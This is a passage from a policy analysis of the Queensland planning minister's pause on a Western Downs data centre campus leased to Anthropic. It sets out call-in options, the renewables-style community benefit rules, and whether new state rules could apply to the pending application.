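| Theodore | 170 | 1,932 hectares | None listed by 17 April 2025 | None set |

The later orders are in the Queensland Government Gazettes of 5 March and 4 April. They directed the state's planning chief, who was assessing the projects, to go ahead and decide, but did not require approval.

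Bleijie released Bungaban after 48 days, less than half of the four months. He wrote that he had received more information, that the developer had consulted widely, and that it could supply enough detail about housing its workers and removing the turbines at the end of their life. The amount of vegetation to be cleared can't have been decisive, because Bungaban would clear far less than the others but Wongalee, which was released next, would clear the most.

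If Bleijie takes the same approach to the campus, Zerra DC could shorten the pause by answering the main questions early. It could name its electricity suppliers, show that Powerlink can connect the first building and explain where the construction water would come from.

Bleijie's 2025 pause on the wind farms differs from this one in two ways. The wind farms were under code assessment, so the public had no formal say, and Bleijie gave this as one of his reasons for pausing them. The council has already collected submissions on the campus. Bleijie also directed a state official in 2025, but in the Western Downs he has held up an elected council.

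### The possible outcomes

| What happens next | Who decides on the campus | Earliest timing | Can people appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause runs out | The council | Late February or March 2027 | Yes |
| Bleijie orders the council to decide | The council | Possibly before the 60 days are up | Yes |
| Bleijie orders conditions for any approval | The council, but it must include his conditions | After that order | Yes, though perhaps not against his conditions |
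| Bleijie orders another pause | The council, unless he calls the application in | At least 20 business days after the new order | Not until there is a decision |
| Bleijie calls in the application | The minister | Spring 2027 in the northern hemisphere (April or May), if he calls it in at the end of the pause | No |

Under a less familiar part of the Act, the minister can also declare an application to be "State facilitated development", and the head of the planning department then decides it. The declaration requires at least 15 business days for comments and ends any appeal against a council decision. The project must serve an "urban purpose" and be a priority for the state. Urban purposes include industry but exclude rural uses, so a data centre on industrial land surrounded by farmland might qualify.

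This route could matter if Bleijie missed the deadline for a call-in, because the Act's ban covers only call-ins. He could also wait for the planning rules the government is now writing.

If Bleijie calls in the campus and approves it himself, opponents will blame him, and he will also have taken away their appeal rights. The state would still get the investment if the council approved the campus with strict conditions, and the council would take much of the blame. That is a reason to expect him to leave the decision with the council if he can, but he might accept the blame to protect the project from a long court case.

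### What each side wants from the pause

Bleijie said he wanted the investment and jobs that data centres could bring, while making sure they "help lower power prices and protect our water and data sovereignty". He also wanted to keep them out of "people's backyards", which is a smaller concern at Kogan than in a suburb. Lowering power prices is the hardest of these aims because the campus would add so much demand.

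In September the state government and the council wanted to go "full steam ahead", in the words of an earlier report in The Queenslander. By 1 December Mayor Andrew Smith backed the delay. He said that before anyone decided, people deserved confidence that "the right questions have been asked" and that there were solutions to the project's effects. The pause gives his council more time to get help from state experts on electricity and water. It also means the council doesn't have to choose straight away between the promised jobs and hundreds of objections.

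Western Downs Says Pause got the delay it wanted. Angela Prenzler's complaint about the lack of specific laws suggests that the group also hopes for stronger rules before the council decides. The order does not guarantee such rules, and the council could approve the same plans once the pause ends.

Zerra DC and Anthropic said they were confident they would continue working with the state and the council. Constantin reports that they repeated the phrase in Bleijie's order, calling the campus "a complex and significant project". They also described the Western Downs as one of the best places in Australia for AI infrastructure. Their positive response may be partly tactical, since companies that need a permit have little reason to criticise the minister who could decide their application. But they could also benefit from the delay if it produced clear conditions that lenders could rely on, and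 a state-backed approval would probably be harder to overturn in court.

### Criticisms of ministerial intervention

The state's website says call-ins are reserved for "exceptional circumstances". At least five applications faced a proposed call-in between June 2025 and February 2026. That is a tiny share of those Queensland councils handle, but enough for developers and residents to see a call-in as a real possibility for any large, disputed project.

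Two of the five were on the Sunshine Coast, where a coalition of community groups urged Bleijie not to step in, according to Sunshine Coast News (2025). One was a large tourist park and the other an event site that could hold 35,000 people a day. Both were close to the Pumicestone Passage, a protected coastal waterway, or its catchment. Opponents feared losing their appeal rights and wanted the government to release more of the documents.

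Opponents of other projects have had reason to welcome a call-in. In February 2026 Bleijie proposed calling in a Boral quarry at Reedy Creek on the Gold Coast. The Queensland Government's *Crisafulli Government to issue proposed call-in notice for Reedy Creek Quarry* (2026) attributes this to community concern about the quarry's impact. People had ten business days to comment. Mackay and Whitsunday Life (2026) reported that Glen Kelly, a state MP, offered to help residents write submissions on whether Bleijie should call in two battery projects.

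Whether residents like a call-in therefore depends largely on what they expect the minister to decide. Opponents in the Western Downs have reason to be wary, because a call-in would give the decision to a member of a government that has already praised the project. Crisafulli announced Anthropic's lease in parliament as a success for the state. Smith has praised the promised jobs too, but residents can appeal if his council approves the campus.

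There is still a good case for some state involvement, because the council answers to about 35,000 people while the campus could affect power bills across Queensland. A direction can address much of that problem without a call-in, since Bleijie could order the council to include conditions on electricity supply in any approval. The council would still make the decision, and the people who wrote to it would keep their right to challenge an approval in court.

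## The state rules being written, and how they could apply to this application

Queensland intends to take over the approval of data centres from councils and require developers to show community support, Constantin reports, citing Reuters. No draft law, regulation or consultation paper appeared to be public in early December 2026. The best available guide to the new rules is those the same government imposed on wind and solar farms in July 2025 and on large batteries in December 2025. Those rules also applied to projects whose developers had already lodged applications, as WDDP has for the campus.

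### What Queensland has published

| Change or aim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centres cannot become State strategic projects | Passed by parliament on 26 August | McCredie and Meurling |
| The government is developing planning rules for data centres | Bleijie told parliament | McCredie and Meurling |
| Data centres should help lower power prices and protect water | Bleijie's statement on the pause | The Queenslander |
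| The state would approve data centres instead of councils | Press report | Constantin |
| Developers would have to show community support | Press report | Constantin |

A related document, the Queensland Government's *State Planning Policy* (2026), is public in draft. It lists 12 state interests, including energy, water and agriculture, and prevails over local planning schemes where the two conflict. The planning minister considers the policy when deciding whether to call in an application. But it gives no state interest priority over another, so it would not settle how to weigh a new industry against the electricity it uses. In his foreword, Bleijie names defence, biomedicine and biofuels as emerging industries but does not mention data centres.

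### The fast track that parliament closed to data centres

The August law lets the minister declare a State strategic project if it is critical or essential to Queensland, or if it would contribute significantly to the government's objectives. The declaration does not approve the project, but it gives the minister and the developer access to several powers. Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland* described them the day before the bill passed:

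| Power | What it does | What it could have done at Kogan |
|---|---|---|
| State significance notice | Makes the body deciding an application consult the minister, and generally rules out appeals by third parties | Left the decision with the council but ended residents' appeal rights |
| Modification order | Changes how other state laws apply to one project | Merged or shortened some steps, though not removed the need for development approval |
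| Access authority | Lets a developer enter land to investigate it or, as a last resort, do limited preparatory work | Helped the developer survey a route for a pipeline or power line |
| Compulsory acquisition | Takes private land for the project | Secured land for that route, since the owner of the main site had already consented |

Before any compulsory acquisition, a developer must also negotiate with the landowner in good faith for at least six months and then make a final unconditional offer, according to Gadens.

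Protection from appeals would probably have helped WDDP most, because several hundred people may have the right to challenge an approval. Bleijie would also have had a formal say in the council's decision without having to call in the application.

Parliament excluded wind, solar and battery projects in the same amendment, and Bleijie said the government would manage data centres "like we did with other renewable energy projects". The exclusion protects social impact rules that already existed for renewables, but it keeps data centres off the fast track until the government has written some for them.

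Bleijie wanted to regulate renewables so that their approvals process would be "a level playing field" with other industries, RenewEconomy reports. In the Queensland Government's *Crisafulli Government empowers communities on battery energy storage systems* (2025), he also complained that developers faced 77 different sets of rules, one for each council, many of them written before anyone planned large batteries. Data centre developers also face different rules in each council, many of them written before anyone planned large data centres.

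The comparison is weaker on electricity, because a wind farm adds to the power supply and a data centre draws on it. The renewables rules were made for effects on the surrounding community, so copying them would leave out electricity, which is where a rural council most needs help.

### How the rules for wind, solar and batteries work

A developer has to do a social impact assessment before lodging a development application. It has to consult the public and report on community engagement, its workforce, housing, local purchasing, and health and wellbeing. The legal definition of a social impact also includes effects on people's livelihoods, the community's values, and services such as schools and hospitals, according to McCullough Robertson's *Queensland planning reform* (2025). Where practical, the developer has to consider the combined effect of its project and others nearby, which in the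 Western Downs would include gas fields, solar farms and batteries.

The developer then negotiates a community benefit agreement with the council. This is a binding contract that can provide money, roads, housing, training or local jobs. If the assessment finds social impacts in another council's area, that council must also be a party. This could include Toowoomba's council if many of the campus's workers lived there.

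Once the two sides agree to negotiate, they must do so in good faith, and the head of the state planning department can arrange mediation. If they still cannot agree, the developer can ask the same official for a waiver. The developer cannot lodge its application without an agreement or a waiver.

Once both documents are complete, the developer applies to the State Assessment and Referral Agency (SARA), part of the planning department. The project goes through impact assessment, so the public can see the plans and comment. SARA judges it against a state code. The battery code covers fire and other hazards, wildlife, farmland, noise, lighting, neighbouring uses and the removal of equipment at the end of the project's life (Evans, 2026, *Queensland Plugs Big Batteries Into The Community Benefit And Social Impact Framework*).

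| Use | Rules began | Assessment and agreement required for | State code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 18 July 2025 | Any size | 23 |
| Solar farm | 18 July 2025 | 1 MW or more | 26 |
| Battery | 12 December 2025 | 50 MW or more | 27 |

Councils still decide applications for smaller solar farms. Sources differ on who decides applications for smaller batteries. According to McCullough Robertson's *New planning rules for battery energy storage systems*, councils still do, but Evans writes that councils keep only the applications they already had and that new ones go to SARA. Evans's account fits the government's statement that SARA would assess all battery projects except the very small ones that need no application.

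The state could extend this system to data centres fairly easily. The Queensland Government's *Bill Overview* described wind and large solar farms as the uses the system would cover "initially". The government lists those uses in a regulation, so it was able to add batteries without a new Act. Data centres would need a different measure of size, because the existing thresholds are for electricity output. The obvious choice is IT load or demand on the grid, and each building at Kogan would far exceed the 15 MW threshold that New South Wales uses.

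A code for data centres would also need new standards for where the electricity comes from and how data centres affect other customers' bills, since none of the headings that Evans lists covers either. The battery code's standards for noise and farmland would need little change, and its fire standards could apply to backup batteries and stored diesel.

The campus's own batteries probably do not bring it under the existing rules, because the government's statement describes those rules as being for "stand-alone" batteries and the campus's batteries would serve the data centres.

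### What "community support" could mean

If Queensland follows the renewables model, a developer would have to consult residents and reach an agreement with their elected council, but would not have to win a vote or show that most residents approve. Zerra DC could meet that requirement despite the 595 submissions that objected or asked for a delay, as long as Western Downs Regional Council signed an agreement.

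The public also has a smaller role in negotiating the agreement than in the assessment. The Queensland Government's guide *Community Benefit Agreements* (2025) encourages councils and developers to involve residents in the negotiations but does not require it. Neighbours can make private deals with a developer, but those are separate from the council's agreement.

The state could choose a stricter test, such as a survey of residents. That would give them more power than they have over wind farms, which would be a considerable risk for a government that wants data centres built.

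### What an agreement might be worth

Queensland sets no price for a community benefit agreement. Its guide gives examples of how others calculate contributions. Banana Shire, a council in central Queensland, asks projects worth more than A$50 million to put 0.7% of their capital value towards housing. New South Wales suggests A$850 a year per megawatt for solar farms and A$1,050 for wind farms. Nobody designed these rates for data centres, but they give an idea of the range:

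| Method | Calculation for the campus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Banana Shire, on construction cost | 0.7% × A$14.5bn | A$101.5m, once |
| Banana Shire, on full reported value | 0.7% × A$31.9bn | A$223.3m, once |
| New South Wales solar rate | A$850 × 1,440 MW | A$1.22m a year |
| New South Wales wind rate | A$1,050 × 1,440 MW | A$1.51m a year |

Over 30 years, the wind rate would bring in about A$45 million before inflation, less than half the lowest Banana Shire figure. The choice of method would affect the total more than negotiating the percentage. For a district of roughly 14,000 households, A$101.5 million is about A$7,250 each.

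The developer could probably afford A$101.5 million. The 360 MW building in the earlier example earns A$360 million a year after running expenses, so this is less than four months' income from one building. A developer that loses rent with each month of delay has a strong reason to settle. This gives the council more bargaining power than it has now, when it can set conditions on matters such as noise and roads but has limited power to demand money for wider benefits.

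The possible waiver weakens that power, because WDDP could ask the planning department for one if the council asked for too much. The effect depends largely on how often the department grants waivers, and there appear to be no published figures on this.

The social impact assessment might be as useful as the money, because WDDP would have to plan for its permanent workforce and their housing. To do that, it would have to reconcile its jobs estimate with its traffic forecast.

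### The record of the rules so far

There is little public evidence on how well the system works. As the rules began, McCullough Robertson predicted that the system would delay wind farms, solar farms and batteries. Testing that prediction would require the number of agreements signed and applications lodged, and the months spent on each.

In October 2025 the Queensland Government (2025) issued a toolkit after councils asked for help with the approvals process. PV Tech's *Australia* reports that councils had welcomed guidance because large renewable projects are difficult to assess without specialist knowledge. It also describes Queensland as becoming less attractive to investors, but attributes this to policy uncertainty in general. The community benefit system was only one of several changes that made large solar farms harder to build.

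Bleijie refused the Moonlight Range wind farm and paused three others before the rules took effect, so those decisions are not examples of a project failing its social impact assessment or of a council refusing to sign.

### Whether new rules would bind an application lodged in August

The Planning Act generally requires a council to assess an application against the planning rules in force when the developer lodged it, though the council can give weight to newer ones. WDDP could therefore expect the council to judge the campus mainly by the rules in force in August 2026.

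The government set this rule aside for renewables. When the wind and solar rules started, undecided applications had to meet the new requirements, according to the Queensland Government's *Landmark renewable laws switch-on regional community benefits from today* (2025). The battery regulation treated undecided applications for 50 MW or more as "not properly made", Evans explains. Their developers had to complete a social impact assessment, sign an agreement and apply again to SARA. McCullough Robertson noted that even projects late in the process got no exemption.

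The government announced the final rules for battery developers on the afternoon of 11 December 2025, only a day before they took effect.

The Queensland Government appears to have the legal power to apply new rules to existing data centre applications, as it did for batteries. The Planning Act's part on social impact assessment has a section headed "Regulation about pre-existing applications". A court could strike down a regulation that went beyond what the Act allows, but one that copied the battery rules would be hard to challenge on that ground.

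WDDP could still object on the principle, set out in Queensland's Legislative Standards Act, that laws should not harm people's rights retrospectively. The Queensland Government's *Explanatory Notes for Amendments to be moved during consideration in detail* (2025) defended some backdated infrastructure charges on the grounds that they only confirmed what the law had always intended. The government could not make that argument for new data centre rules. However, the principle is a standard for drafting laws, and parliament can still pass a law that departs from it. The government could also reply that a developer with an undecided application has no approval to lose.

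The battery rules exempted projects that already had a decision. If Queensland used the same wording for data centres, the new rules would not have applied to the campus if the council had approved it before they started. Bleijie's direction prevents the council from approving it until at least late February 2027. The state could plausibly finish the rules by then, since it took 147 days to extend its wind and solar farm rules to batteries, and there are 183 days between parliament's vote in August and 25 February.

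All three precedents suggest that new rules would cover the campus, as does the government's choice to hold up the council while it writes them. The main reason for doubt is political. Crisafulli's government has been much keener on data centres than on wind farms, and a full restart could endanger an investment that the premier announced in parliament. The rules will probably apply in some form, but the government may well choose a milder approach than it took with batteries.

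### What follows in each case

| | Existing applications exempt | Application moves to the state but stays alive | Application has to start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The council | SARA | SARA |
| Social impact assessment and agreement | Voluntary | Possibly required before a decision | Required before lodging, unless waived |
| The submissions already made | Still count | Count if the rules preserve them | Probably lapse |
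| Earliest decision | Soon after the pause | Some months after the pause | Probably 2028 |

This table leaves aside a call-in.

If the campus is exempt, the council could still use a new state code as a guide. WDDP could also offer a community benefit agreement, though the council could not require one. Offering one would be sensible, because a signed agreement might persuade some objectors not to appeal and would let the council point to specific benefits for the community if it approved the campus.

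A restart would take much longer. If the rules began on 1 March 2027 and the assessment and negotiations took six months, WDDP could apply again on 1 September. Public submissions on its August 2026 application closed 87 days after the council received it, and at that pace they would close on 27 November. SARA would probably decide in 2028, too late for Anthropic's 2027 target, and Zerra DC might have to ask Anthropic to extend any deadline in the lease.

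Residents who wanted a right of appeal would probably also need to write a new submission, because the old ones concern an application that would no longer legally exist. The Planning Act also limits some appeal rights for projects that require social impact assessment. An opponent who missed the second notice could end up with fewer rights than in November 2026.

Moving the application to SARA without cancelling it would avoid much of this. The government could keep the existing submissions and require WDDP to finish the assessment and sign an agreement before SARA decided. The government did not do this for batteries. WDDP would also have less reason to negotiate quickly if its application were already in. But several hundred people would not have to make their submissions again.

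The application also covers a workers' village and a concrete plant. New rules might send only the data centres to SARA and leave the other uses with the council, which could then approve a village for a project that the state refused. Assessing all three together would be simpler.

### The case for and against moving the decision to the state

The best argument for the change is that a state agency could build up staff who understand grid connections, cooling and backup generators, while a rural council will rarely see a project this large. The agency would also apply the same standards in Dalby as in Ipswich.

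People near Kogan would gain less. Impact assessment was new to many battery projects in December 2025, but the campus is already going through it, and residents have had their chance to comment. The renewables model would add the social impact assessment, the agreement and an expert decision-maker, but the decision would be made in Brisbane.

The battery reforms took the decision on applications away from councils, so Bleijie was only partly right to present them as giving councils more power. A council's influence now comes before the application, when it can refuse to sign. But the official who formally decides the application can also waive the council's signature, so this protection depends on the department choosing not to waive it.

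Councils have accepted this bargain before. The Local Government Association of Queensland, which represents them, asked for batteries to be included and welcomed the result. Its chief executive, Alison Smith, said in a Queensland Government statement (2025) that "no one knows their communities like local councils do". That is as much a reason to leave the final decision with councils as to consult them. The association's support for the battery rules does not show that it would give up decisions on data centres, which could bring a council far more jobs and income from rates, the local property tax.

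That income is a reason to move the decision away from Western Downs Regional Council, which has to judge the campus impartially even though its district would gain jobs and its budget would gain rates. A community benefit agreement would worsen the conflict of interest if the council kept the decision, because it would be negotiating for perhaps A$100 million from a developer whose application it was about to decide. Under the renewables model, the council negotiates for the district and SARA decides the application, which reduces that conflict.

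But the state also has interests in the project. It owns the company that would connect the campus to the grid and a coal station that could sell the campus electricity. Its premier has also praised the project. SARA's officials may be more expert than the council's and less dependent on local income, but they work in a department that answers to Bleijie. Residents who distrust the council because the mayor likes the promised jobs have no obvious reason to trust the state more. A published code with firm limits on noise, water and power supply would help, because people could check the decision against it.

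Any large wind farm, solar farm or battery built in Queensland to supply the campus would also need its own social impact assessment and agreement. If the federal standards planned for 2027 require new renewable supply, as W.Media reports Canberra originally proposed, the developer could need agreements with several councils. The rules would then delay the campus's power supply as well as its construction.
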